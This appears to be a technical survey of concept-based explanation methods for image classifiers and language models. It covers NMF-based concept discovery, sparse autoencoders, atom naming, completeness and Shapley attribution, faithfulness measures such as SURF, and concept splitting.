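*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) replaced ACE's segments and clusters with NMF. Its method, ICE, treats the activation at each position of a convolutional layer's map as one row of *A*. NMF then gives each position a weight for every concept, so a region of a dog's face can have positive weights for both "eyes" and "mouth".

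Weights also help when a concept varies in strength. Clustering can separate activations near (1, 0) from those near (4, 0) even though they contain the same concept in different amounts, whereas NMF can code both with one atom. "Invertible" in the title means that multiplying the codes by the dictionary approximately recovers the activations, so one can feed these to the later layers and see how far the prediction changes.

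To compare NMF with clustering and PCA, the researchers recruited 157 people online and divided them into nine groups, one for each combination of three methods and three classifiers. Each question showed an image with one concept highlighted, alongside five candidate concepts from the same class, each illustrated with example images. Participants chose the candidate that matched the highlighted concept, so random guessing would be correct 20 percent of the time.

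| Classifier | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, bird species | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF did significantly better than PCA for all three classifiers, but significantly better than clustering only for Inception V3. People found PCA's concepts the hardest to recognise, yet PCA was the most faithful to the network in a separate test on the two ResNet-50 classifiers, where replacing the activations with its approximations changed the predictions least. Asking people whether an explanation feels clear is a poor substitute for testing what they learned from it. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, participants who saw PCA's concepts were 78 percent confident on average, about the same as those who saw NMF's, but they were right only half as often.

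### CRAFT: breaking a concept into parts

ACE and ICE require the user to choose a layer, and that choice affects how fine-grained the concepts are. A classifier's later layers tend to produce similar activations for everything that belongs to one class, so concepts that are distinct in an earlier layer can merge. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) proposed starting near the output and going back to earlier layers only where a concept is hard to understand.

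CRAFT collects the images that the network assigns to a class, including misclassified ones, because it aims to explain the network, not the labels. It takes random crops of these images, averages each crop's activations over all positions, and applies non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to learn a dictionary of concept vectors. For the class "chain saw", these vectors appeared to represent the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. To describe a new image with these concepts, CRAFT keeps the dictionary fixed and finds the non-negative weights that best reconstruct the image's activation.

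If a concept looks like a jumble, CRAFT takes the 10 percent of crops with the highest weights for it and runs NMF again on their activations in an earlier layer. This produces sub-concepts, which the user can break down further in the same way. CRAFT also estimates how important each concept is to the class and draws a heat map for each concept on a given image. In one example, ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts were "dirt" and "ski pants", which suggests that the network associated shovels with people clearing snow.

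Fel and colleagues tested the recursion with 36 machine-learning experts and 37 laypeople. Participants tried to find the one crop among five that came from a different concept of the same class. Experts found it 70 percent of the time for the original concepts and 75 percent for sub-concepts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Laypeople improved from 61 to 67 percent, which was barely significant. In another task, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts and said which it fitted better. About three quarters of the answers from both experts and laypeople favoured the sub-concept. A narrower group will usually look more like any one of its members, so this result shows that the recursion produces tighter groups, but not that sub-concepts are better units for an explanation.

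A further experiment tested whether the explanations helped people predict the network's output. Participants studied images with the network's predictions and an explanation, then predicted its output on new images. The utility score is their accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations, so a score above 1 is an improvement. The three tasks were to spot a bias in a network that distinguished huskies from wolves, to learn which cues a network used to classify leaves, and to understand why a network confused kit foxes and red foxes.

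| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best saliency method for that task | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and heat maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT clearly helped people predict the network on huskies and wolves, but on leaves it was only slightly better than saliency maps. No method helped with the foxes, and the concept-based explanations seem to have made people's predictions worse. In the first task, most of the gain came from the concepts themselves, and adding heat maps to show where each concept appeared raised the score further.

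### How a sparse autoencoder works

ACE, ICE and CRAFT usually extract about ten concepts for each class. Researchers who study large language models want concepts that cover everything the model handles, which may require a dictionary with many more atoms than the layer has neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a dictionary from activations on all kinds of input at once.

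It has two parts. The encoder computes a code *z* from an activation *x*, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

*z* = ReLU((*x* − *b*)*W* + *c*),

*x̂* = *zD* + *b*.

*W* holds the encoder's weights, *D* is the dictionary, and *b* and *c* are learned offsets. The expansion factor is the number of atoms divided by the number of neurons. When it is above 1, the SAE could reconstruct its input well just by copying each neuron into its own atom, so training also has to keep most of the code at zero.

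The original way to do this is to add a penalty on the total size of the code, so that training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …),

where λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. The penalty has a side effect. Suppose an activation is exactly 2 times an atom of length 1, so that the correct weight is 2. Training minimises (2 − *z*)² + λ*z*, and the minimum is at *z* = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the weight is 1.8, so the code understates how strongly the concept is present.

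Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and kept only the *k* largest weights, setting the rest to zero. For the earlier activation (2, 1), a dictionary with atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6) has an expansion factor of 1.5. If the encoder uses these same directions and no offsets, the scores are 2, 1 and 2.2. With *k* = 1, only the third score is kept, and the decoder returns 2.2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.76, 1.32), with a squared error of 0.16. Without the third atom, the best reconstruction from a single atom would be (2, 0), with a squared error of 1. A larger dictionary can therefore describe an activation more accurately with the same number of active atoms.

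The sparsity rule has several variants. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists BatchTopK and JumpReLU. BatchTopK keeps the largest weights across a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active atoms than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each atom. Matryoshka SAEs instead nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

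Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of a large SAE's atoms could stop activating during training. They reduced this share by starting the encoder with the same directions as the decoder and by training inactive atoms to account for the remaining reconstruction error. With these changes, they trained an SAE with 16 million atoms on activations from the language model GPT-4, and only 7 percent of its atoms were inactive.

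Using an SAE means assuming that a network uses many concepts but only a few at a time, and that each contributes its own direction. Using an encoder also means assuming that a single layer of weights can identify which atoms are present. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, point out that one can instead solve for the best sparse code separately for each input. This takes more computation, but the code doesn't depend on what an encoder can express or whether it works for unfamiliar inputs.

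Low error with few active atoms doesn't prove that the assumptions hold. Gao and colleagues note that an SAE with unlimited atoms could place one at every point in activation space and reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active atom, without finding any structure. Klotz and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in SAEs for vision models. Larger dictionaries matched human-labelled attributes better, but the matched atoms often responded less reliably when a single attribute of an image changed. Medium-sized dictionaries balanced the two best.

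### How an atom gets its name

These algorithms produce atoms without verbal labels, so researchers usually start by looking at the inputs that activate an atom most and identifying what they have in common. When there are thousands of atoms, researchers often give this job to a model that can describe images.

The images that most activate an atom may share more than the concept it represents. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) describe an atom that a model named "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms" after seeing its top five images. To name the atom without using those images, they fed a blank white picture to a vision-language model, added the atom's direction to the vision part's activations and asked the model what it saw. It described thin, tangled branches with berries but did not mention a bird.

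The researchers then examined the 300 atoms for which the two approaches differed most on one measure of quality. When the top images carried heat maps showing where the atom was active, a background concept was misnamed as an animal in 125 cases. Hiding the inactive parts of the images reduced this to about 20 cases, and the error never occurred with steering on a blank picture.

However, steering was less accurate overall. To test a name, the researchers had an image generator draw it and checked how often the atom responded more strongly to the drawing than to a random photograph. For the model Gemma 3, names from heat-mapped images passed 79 percent of the time and names from steering 68 percent. Using both together raised the pass rate to 84 percent, but the combined method still named an animal in 116 of the 300 cases, apparently a systematic error that the average score doesn't show.

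Another way to check an atom's name is to test whether it predicts the atom's activations. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) adapts this test from language models to images. A captioning model describes each patch of an image in words. A language model then reads the captions from five highly activating images, along with the atom's activation on each patch, and proposes a concept. Next, a language model uses this concept and the captions from ten other images, five highly activating and five random, to predict the activation on each patch. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

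Chiaburu and colleagues checked their scores against human judgements in a user study. They found that the scores did not correlate with common measures for evaluating SAEs, such as reconstruction error and sparsity, and that those measures did not correlate with each other. An SAE that does well on one of these measures may therefore have atoms that people cannot interpret.

Prediction scores can favour explanations that are too broad. Gao and colleagues cite an atom in a language model that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scored highly because it covered every case in which the atom was active, even though it also covered many in which the atom was inactive. They expect this problem to grow with larger dictionaries, whose atoms are more specific.

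A third approach matches the atom's direction to text. It works for models such as CLIP, which was trained on captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on CLIP's image embeddings and computed text embeddings for the 20,000 most frequent English words. They named each atom with the word whose embedding was closest to it in direction. In a user study, the atoms that matched their words most closely had the most consistent images, while many poorly matched atoms seemed to have no clear meaning.

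The vocabulary affects how fine-grained the names are. Two atoms received the same name, a word for bridges, although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When the researchers added those two phrases to the vocabulary, each atom received the correct one. When they instead removed the original word, the atoms were named "prague" and "lisbon", after cities with well-known arch and suspension bridges, respectively. Two atoms with the same name may therefore represent different concepts, and an odd name may only mean that the vocabulary lacked a better one.

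*Sparse CLIP* (2026) uses a more direct method for a model whose features respond to both text and images. It runs 98,619 words through the model and names each feature after the words that activate it most. The feature named "dog" also responded to photographs of dogs, abstract logos and the word "dog" written in an image.

Researchers can compare atoms with existing image labels, but an atom that is active on birds with striped bellies may respond to something else those birds share. Klotz and colleagues built pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly is solid or striped, and checked whether the atoms matched to that attribute switched on or off as expected. Of the measures they evaluated, only this test and their matching score reliably distinguished trained sparse autoencoders from untrained ones with random weights.

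Schnake and colleagues avoid the naming problem by choosing the dictionary beforehand. Its atoms describe the input instead of the activations and have known meanings, such as an edge at a certain angle or a standard waveform in a heart recording. However, this makes the description less efficient. On handwritten digits, a dictionary of about 10,000 predefined edge patterns had almost twice the reconstruction error of one with 800 learned atoms.

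### What a dictionary of 32,000 atoms contained

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the largest published dictionaries for a vision model. The model, DINOv2, is general-purpose and learned from images without labels. It divides each image into patches and computes an activation of 768 numbers for each patch and for five extra tokens: a "cls" token that summarises the image and four "registers" that can hold other global information.

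The SAE was trained on activations from 1.4 million ImageNet images. It had 32,000 atoms, an expansion factor of about 42, and an average of eight active atoms per token. Each atom had to be a weighted average of real activations, which prevents atoms from pointing to parts of the space that the network never uses and makes the results more consistent across training runs. The reconstructions captured over 88 percent of the variance in the activations.

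The team examined the dictionary atoms that contributed most to three tasks. For classification, many were objects or parts of objects, as expected. But for several classes, including "rabbit", "fox" and "cat", one of the top three atoms was of a type the researchers called "Elsewhere". In a picture of a rabbit, such an atom was active on many of the patches around the animal but not on the animal itself, and it became inactive when the researchers masked the rabbit. A heat map of the atom would wrongly suggest that the classifier relied on the background, and naming the atom from its most active patches would probably lead to the same mistake.

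For segmentation, which means outlining the objects in an image, all 50 of the most important atoms responded to edges and contours. For estimating depth, which DINOv2 had never been trained on, the researchers altered images to remove one kind of cue at a time, for example by blurring away shadows. The atoms fell into three main groups, which depended on perspective lines, shading or changes in fine texture, although some relied on a mixture.

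Other atoms depended on the type or position of the token. Three were active throughout the dataset rather than sparsely, and indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. One atom was active only on the cls token, in every image. Hundreds were active only on the registers, and those the researchers inspected corresponded to properties of the whole image, such as its lighting, motion blur, lens distortion or artistic style. Methods that use only crops or segments, such as ACE and CRAFT, would have trouble finding concepts like these.

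Some atoms came in pairs that pointed in almost opposite directions, such as vertical and horizontal lines, or white and black shirts. The weights in this SAE cannot be negative, so it needs two atoms to cover both ends of what may be a single scale. The number of atoms is therefore not the number of concepts. These groups are also not a complete survey, since the researchers mostly examined atoms that mattered for a task or had unusual statistics. The directions clustered more than expected under the linear representation hypothesis, which led the team to propose that concepts in DINOv2 are regions of activation space.

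## Whether the concepts account for the prediction

To judge whether concepts explain a network's output, researchers need to distinguish four properties. A concept is present if researchers can read it from the network's activations, and important if the output depends on it. A set of concepts is complete if it contains enough information to recover the network's predictions. An explanation consists of the concepts and the importance it assigns to each, and it is faithful if it reproduces what the network computes.

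Fel and colleagues illustrate the difference between a concept's presence and its importance with a photograph of a St Bernard on grass. A dictionary may need a "grass" atom to rebuild the activations even if the classifier doesn't use grass to identify the breed. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) found a similar difference in language models by removing a property from their activations and checking whether their predictions changed. How well a probe could read a property was a poor guide to whether the model used it.

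Probes can find concepts that do not affect the prediction and miss concepts that do. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the patches that contained objects, but replacing those patches' activations with ones from another image did not change the answer. In middle layers, the same replacement changed the answer even though probes could recover little about the count.

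An explanation can also be unfaithful even when its set of concepts is complete. The set may contain all the necessary information, but the explanation may assign the wrong importance to each concept.

### Completeness and ConceptSHAP

Ten concepts may all have high TCAV scores and still be too few to explain a network's predictions. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score for how close a set comes to being enough:

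completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (network's accuracy − chance).

Suppose a classifier with 100 equally common classes is right 90 percent of the time, and predictions from the concepts alone are right 80 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 1 percent of the time, so the completeness is (0.80 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 0.89. This means the concepts recover about 89 percent of the network's advantage over guessing.

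To measure the accuracy from concepts alone, the researchers replace each patch's activation with a list of readings, one per concept, and set weak readings to zero. A small added network turns the readings back into activations, and the original network's later layers compute the prediction from these. The researchers train only the added network, to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

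Completeness defined this way measures how often predictions made from the concepts are correct, not how often they match the network's. Two classifiers that are each right on 90 percent of images can disagree on as many as 20 percent, so a completeness of 1 does not guarantee that the concepts reproduce the network's predictions.

Completeness is measured for a set of concepts, and a concept that seems useless alone may be essential in combination with others. Suppose a network answers "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, and each is present half the time, independently of the other. Knowing whether one concept is present leaves both answers equally likely, so its completeness is 0, but the two together have a completeness of 1. TCAV could miss both concepts. Among the "yes" images, strengthening the first concept raises the "yes" score in the half where the second is absent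 and lowers it in the half where the second is present. The first concept's TCAV score is therefore 0.5, the same as for a concept with no effect.

ConceptSHAP divides the completeness score among the concepts by means of Shapley values, which come from game theory. It adds the concepts one at a time, records how much each raises the completeness, and averages over every possible order. Suppose "striped" alone has a completeness of 0.40, "hooved" alone 0.60, and the two together 0.89. If "striped" comes first, it adds 0.40 and "hooved" adds 0.49. In the other order, "hooved" adds 0.60 and "striped" adds 0.29. The averages are 0.345 for "striped" and 0.545 for "hooved", which sum to 0.89. In general, the share of concept *i* among *m* concepts is

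*s*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*m* − |*S*| − 1)! / *m*!] × [η(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − η(*S*)],

where η is completeness and the sum runs over every set *S* of concepts that leaves out *i*. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the concepts in *S* come before *i*.

Only Shapley values divide the score among the concepts in a way that satisfies four properties. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable concepts receive equal shares, a concept that never adds anything receives zero, and the shares for a weighted sum of two scores are the same weighted sum of the shares for each. Because of the last property, researchers can break the shares down by class. The number of possible sets of concepts doubles with every added concept, so researchers have to estimate the shares for large collections.

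Yeh and colleagues also used completeness to discover concepts. Their method learns directions that make the recovered predictions accurate, while drawing each direction towards its nearest patches and pushing different directions apart. They tested it on synthetic images containing up to 15 kinds of shape, only five of which determined the labels. Volunteers who were shown the patches closest to each of five discovered concepts identified all five relevant shapes. They identified an average of three with ACE's concepts and just under four with PCA's.

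In a classifier of film reviews, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. Two covered negative phrases and two covered mostly positive ones. Their ConceptSHAP scores were 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141. These should add up to the completeness of 0.97 but add up to only 0.90, so small differences between them may mean little.

A further test on the reviews shows that a concept with a larger share of completeness can have a smaller effect on the output. Yeh and colleagues added five phrases typical of one concept to the end of each review. Phrases for the first concept, such as "wasting my time", lowered the average score from 0.516 to 0.103, where higher scores are more positive. Phrases for the second lowered it only to 0.364, although that concept had the higher ConceptSHAP score. They suggest that the second concept helps with mildly negative reviews that the first does not cover. If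 so, it could contribute more to overall accuracy while having a weaker effect on any one review.

### Importance as attribution

Existing attribution methods estimate how much each pixel contributes to a prediction. Fel and colleagues showed how to apply these methods to concepts. Feeding the product of the code and the dictionary to the later layers makes the class score a function of the code, so the methods can estimate the contribution of each weight in the code instead of each pixel.

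Suppose a St Bernard photograph has a weight of 2 on "fur" and 3 on "grass", and the class score rises by 1.5 per unit of fur and by 0.1 per unit of grass. The gradient method assigns 1.5 to fur and 0.1 to grass. Multiplying each gradient by its weight gives contributions of 3.0 and 0.3, so fur contributes ten times as much as grass, even though grass has the larger weight. Occlusion, which sets one weight to zero and records the fall in the score, gives the same contributions.

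This view of importance covers the methods already in use. The gradient with respect to a concept's weight is the directional derivative used in TCAV, which ACE and ICE use to rank their concepts. CRAFT multiplies the weights by random numbers between 0 and 1 and estimates how much of the resulting variation in the class score involves each concept. Fel and colleagues derived seven more measures from existing attribution methods.

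Attribution also measures a concept's importance for each image, whereas TCAV gives one score for a whole class. In ResNet-50, the texture of the peel was the most important concept for about 90 percent of the lemon images. When the most important concept was a pile of round, yellow objects, the classifier was right only 40 percent of the time. It also labelled an orange "lemon", apparently because of its peel.

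All these scores describe the prediction that the network makes from the rebuilt activations, which may differ from its original prediction. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove how the possible errors are related. They measure completeness against the network's own outputs instead of the correct labels, and show that

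completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ *L* × reconstruction error.

The fidelity error is the typical difference between the original outputs and those from the rebuilt activations, and *L* is the most the output can change per unit change in the activations. If *L* is 50, a reconstruction error of 0.1 guarantees only that the fidelity error is at most 5, which may be enough to change the predicted class. Good reconstruction therefore ensures similar outputs only when the later layers are not very sensitive to changes in the activations.

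*FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in practice. On ImageNet images and a ResNet-34 classifier, ICE rebuilt the activations more accurately than CRAFT, with an error of 0.296 against 0.451, but changed the predicted probabilities more, with a KL divergence of 0.359 against 0.240. In another test, which used images of trains that the network had classified correctly, the network got only 40 percent of them right with CRAFT's reconstructions.

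FACE uses non-negative matrix factorisation with an added penalty for changing the model's predictions. This lowered the KL divergence only slightly on ResNet-34, to 0.220, but on MobileNetV2, a smaller classifier, the divergence was 0.221, compared with 0.400 for CRAFT. Bhusal and colleagues did not test whether people could understand the resulting concepts.

### The case against deletion tests

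A common way to check importance scores is to delete the concepts in order, most important first, and see how quickly the class score falls. In Fel and colleagues' version, deleting a concept means setting its weight in the code to zero. An insertion test starts with every weight at zero and puts the concepts back. Both tests are still used, for example in Elisha and colleagues' 2026 evaluation of ConEx.

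Kumar and Ahuja argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that deletion tests are unreliable. Nobody knows how to delete a concept completely without affecting others, and researchers have tried many ways. They painted the relevant pixels grey to evaluate ACE, filled them in with plausible content in other evaluations, and set the concept's weight to zero to evaluate CRAFT. Results from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

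Deletion can also produce inputs or activations unlike any the network normally handles. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs may behave unpredictably on one with grey holes, so its score may fall because of the holes and not because the concept is missing. Research on pixel-level explanations has shown that someone can alter a model's behaviour on such unrealistic inputs to hide its reliance on a feature in normal ones.

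The second objection is weaker in a network's final layer, where each class score is a weighted sum of the activations. A weighted sum responds to a change in the same way whether or not the activation is realistic. But deletion scores in this layer don't test whether an explanation gets the sizes of the contributions right. Fel and colleagues proved that several attribution methods achieve the best possible deletion score there, and that so does any other method that ranks the concepts in the same order. An explanation that gives fur and grass contributions of 3.0 and 0.3 would score the same as one that gives them 3.0 and 2.9.

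### Complex surrogates and SURF

The alternative to deletion is to compute the output from the explanation, using a calculation called a surrogate, and compare it with the network's output. Kumar and Ahuja think of the surrogate as the reasoning a reader would have to do to get from the concepts to the prediction. If the surrogate is complicated, a reader cannot follow that reasoning, however clear the concepts are.

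By this standard, they found fault with both earlier surrogates. ICE's surrogate rebuilds the activations and runs them through the real final layer. ConceptSHAP's does the same, but first trains a small network to do the rebuilding. Neither uses the importance scores, so errors in the scores go undetected. Both also measure error only on the predicted or correct class.

Their own measure, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), requires no training. For each class, it multiplies the reading on each concept by that concept's importance and adds up the results. It then compares both the resulting class scores and the probabilities with the network's. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences, and ranges from 0 to 1. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the explanation gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the error is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) / 2 = 0.2, meaning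 a fifth of the probability is on the wrong class.

The faithfulness of an explanation can't be checked against an independent record, so Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on explanations they already knew how to rank. They used a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a set of photographs of 101 kinds of object. For the perfect explanation, they copied the network's final layer, using the direction of each class's weights as a concept and the length of those weights as its importance. They then replaced the importance scores with random numbers, and then the directions too. A sound measure should give each successive explanation a worse score.

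| Measure | Exact copy | Random importance | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP's, same top class as the network | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| ICE's, same top class | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF, same top class | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| SURF, probability error | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

The fully random explanation scored best on ConceptSHAP's measure. The measure's surrogate has about a million adjustable parameters, which were evidently enough to recover the predicted class from arbitrary readings. The 9 percent for the exact copy is probably a failure of training, since a mapping that reproduces the network's scores should exist in that case. When the researchers trained the surrogate to match the class scores directly, it reached only about 6 percent in all three cases. The check therefore shows that this way of estimating completeness is unreliable, but it does not refute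 the definition, which assumes the best possible mapping.

ICE's measure could not detect random importance scores because it doesn't use importance scores. Checking only whether the top class matches isn't a good test either. Under SURF, the top class still matched 97.5 percent of the time with random importance scores, even though the probabilities were almost entirely wrong.

### How faithful the discovery methods are

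Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven discovery methods on the same classifier. Each method could use five concepts per class. The sparse autoencoder shares its atoms across all classes, so it had a dictionary of 505 atoms with five active at a time. CDISCO finds directions by singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA. MCD and HU-MCD use subspaces of several dimensions instead of single directions, so each of their concepts can cover more of what the network computes.

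| Method | Probability error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

CRAFT's probability error was about the same as that of the fully random explanation, even though it usually picked the right class. This is possible if, for example, the network gives its chosen class a probability of 0.89, while the explanation gives that class 0.011 and each of the other 100 classes slightly less than 0.01. The explanation then picks the same class as the network, but its probability for that class is off by 0.88.

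The scores seem to be poor mainly because most of these methods learn a separate set of concepts for each class, using only images of that class. The full prediction for a photograph of a piano includes a score for "crab" as well as "piano". The crab concepts come from pictures of crabs, so their values on a piano can be meaningless, and the crab score can be far too high or too low. CRAFT and ICE also fit non-negative weights to each image, and this fitting can work poorly on images unlike those the concepts came from.

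CRAFT was designed to explain the images a network assigns to one class, not to score those images for 100 others, so a low SURF score does not make it useless for explaining a single class. But many questions about a classifier are comparative, such as why it chose a kit fox over a red fox, and answering them requires concepts that work for both classes.

That explanation does not cover ConceptSHAP's poor result, because ConceptSHAP, like the sparse autoencoder, shares concepts across classes. ConceptSHAP's objective is to recover the correct label, not the class scores. The researchers also limited its initial search to 100 concepts to save computation, and expect it would do better with more. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD can reproduce the class scores exactly, but only by including a remainder that has no interpretation. SURF leaves out the remainder because a user would not see it in the explanation.

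On a network that predicts attributes of celebrities' faces, though, the explanation built from MCD's concepts was 96.6 percent accurate, compared with 81.9 percent for the sparse autoencoder and 19.6 percent for CRAFT. Kumar and Ahuja again found the autoencoder most faithful on two other object classifiers, but its probability error was 0.226 for InceptionV3 and 0.567 for VGG11. The user has to choose how many concepts to allow, and allowing more consistently helped only MCD and HU-MCD.

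SURF works only for the final layer, where a weighted sum of concepts fairly describes what the network does. Earlier layers affect the output through many nonlinear steps, and Kumar and Ahuja leave extending SURF to them for future work. SURF also does not test whether people understand the concepts. The explanation that scored perfectly in the randomisation check was the final layer itself, with one direction per class, and a reader would learn nothing from it about why the network chose a class.

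### Building the contributions into the network

Another response is to make the network predict through concepts, as a concept bottleneck model does. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) inserts a sparse autoencoder into an image classifier and passes its reconstruction, instead of the original activation, to the later layers. Because the classifier predicts from the reconstruction, reconstruction error no longer creates a mismatch between the explanation and the prediction.

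The other layers are B-cos layers, which allow the output to be divided exactly into contributions. An ordinary neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a function such as ReLU. A B-cos neuron has no constant, and its weights have length 1. In the simplest nonlinear version, it multiplies the weighted sum by the absolute cosine of the angle between the weights and the input. With weights (0.6, 0.8) and input (3, 1), the weighted sum is 2.6 and the cosine is 0.82, so the output is 2.14. Using the smaller weights (0.49, 0.66) in an ordinary weighted sum gives the same output, with 1.48 coming from the first input and 0.66 from the second.

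For a given image, every layer can be rewritten as a weighted sum of its inputs, and a chain of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Each class score is therefore exactly the sum of the contributions from the concepts in any chosen layer, and each concept's activation is the sum of contributions from the pixels. In one example, an early-layer concept for the colour yellow contributed 4.3 percent of the "school bus" score.

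Adding FaCT's concepts to B-cos networks lowered their ImageNet accuracy by less than 3 percentage points. Classes share these concepts, which makes them useful for studying mistakes. When a network labelled a basketball photograph "volleyball", concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to the scores for both basketball and volleyball, while other concepts contributed to only one. In a user study, 38 volunteers rated FaCT's concepts as easier to interpret than the individual channels of a B-cos network, but the study did not test whether the concepts helped people predict the network's output.

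The researchers also used a deletion test, in which their contribution scores identified important concepts better than earlier measures did. Kumar and Ahuja reject this kind of test, but the exact sums do not depend on it.

Even an exact contribution can differ from the effect of removing the concept, because the weights depend on the input. In the example above, the first input contributes 1.48, but setting it to zero lowers the output by 1.50. The difference is small for one neuron and could be larger over many layers. The sum can also have many terms. FaCT's dictionaries have 8,192 or 16,384 atoms, with 8 to 32 active at each position in the image, so showing only the top few contributions is again an approximation. The guarantee applies only to networks built in this way. Explaining an existing classifier would require replacing it with a FaCT model, which may arrive at its predictions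 differently.

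## Splitting: one human concept spread over several atoms

The importance scores discussed so far belong to individual atoms, but an atom does not always match a category that people use. Rao and colleagues' dictionary, for instance, had one atom for arch bridges and another for suspension bridges. A dictionary splits a human category when several atoms are each active on some of the category's inputs and no atom is active on all of them. If a general atom remains but is inactive on some of these inputs, and narrower atoms are active there instead, the problem is called absorption, which the next section discusses.

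This definition depends only on when the atoms are active, not on how the network uses them. The atoms of a split can therefore be redundant or stand for genuine sub-concepts. Two atoms are redundant if they have the same role in the later layers, so that swapping them would not change the output. An atom stands for a genuine sub-concept if its inputs share a narrower property that the network processes differently from the rest of the category. Both can also occur without splitting. Two atoms with the same role can be active on the same inputs, and a dictionary can have atoms for "terrier" and "poodle" without splitting "dog", as long as it also has an atom for all dogs.

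Whether a category is split depends on which category one chooses. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, make this explicit by treating human concepts and atoms as sets of inputs and comparing the sets. An atom that is active on all terriers and nothing else covers only part of "dog" but matches "terrier" perfectly.

### Recognising a split

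Researchers can use labelled examples to test whether a second atom improves the detection of a category. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) did this for words beginning with a given letter, using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models. They trained probes that could use only one atom, then two, and so on, and scored each probe by F1, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of the category that the probe finds). They counted a split if an extra atom raised F1 by more than a set threshold.

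Suppose one atom is active on 60 percent of the words beginning with L and on no other words. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.6, so F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.6 / (1 + 0.6) = 0.75. Adding a second atom that covers only the other 40 percent raises F1 to 1, while adding a duplicate of the first doesn't change it. In one SAE, a second atom raised F1 considerably for L but hardly at all for N. Splitting was more common in SAEs that allowed fewer active atoms per input.

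Another approach is to compare the pieces with a general atom from a different dictionary. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, calculate how similar their activations should be. Their measure is 0 for atoms that are never active together and 1 for atoms whose weights are always in the same proportion. If a piece accounts for a share *s* of the general atom's activity, measured by squared weights, the similarity is √*s*. Each of four equal pieces therefore has a similarity of only 0.5 to the general atom, even though together they reproduce it exactly. A search for the single best match would miss the split.

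Unrelated atoms are also easily mistaken for parts of one split concept. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) examined an atom for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning". Three narrower atoms passed a common test for sub-concepts because they were active only when the time atom was. Two of them did concern time, but the third responded to political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", on which the time atom was weakly active. *Tree SAE* therefore also requires the directions of both atoms to resemble a probe's direction for the narrower concept. The time atom scored poorly on this requirement for the political concept.

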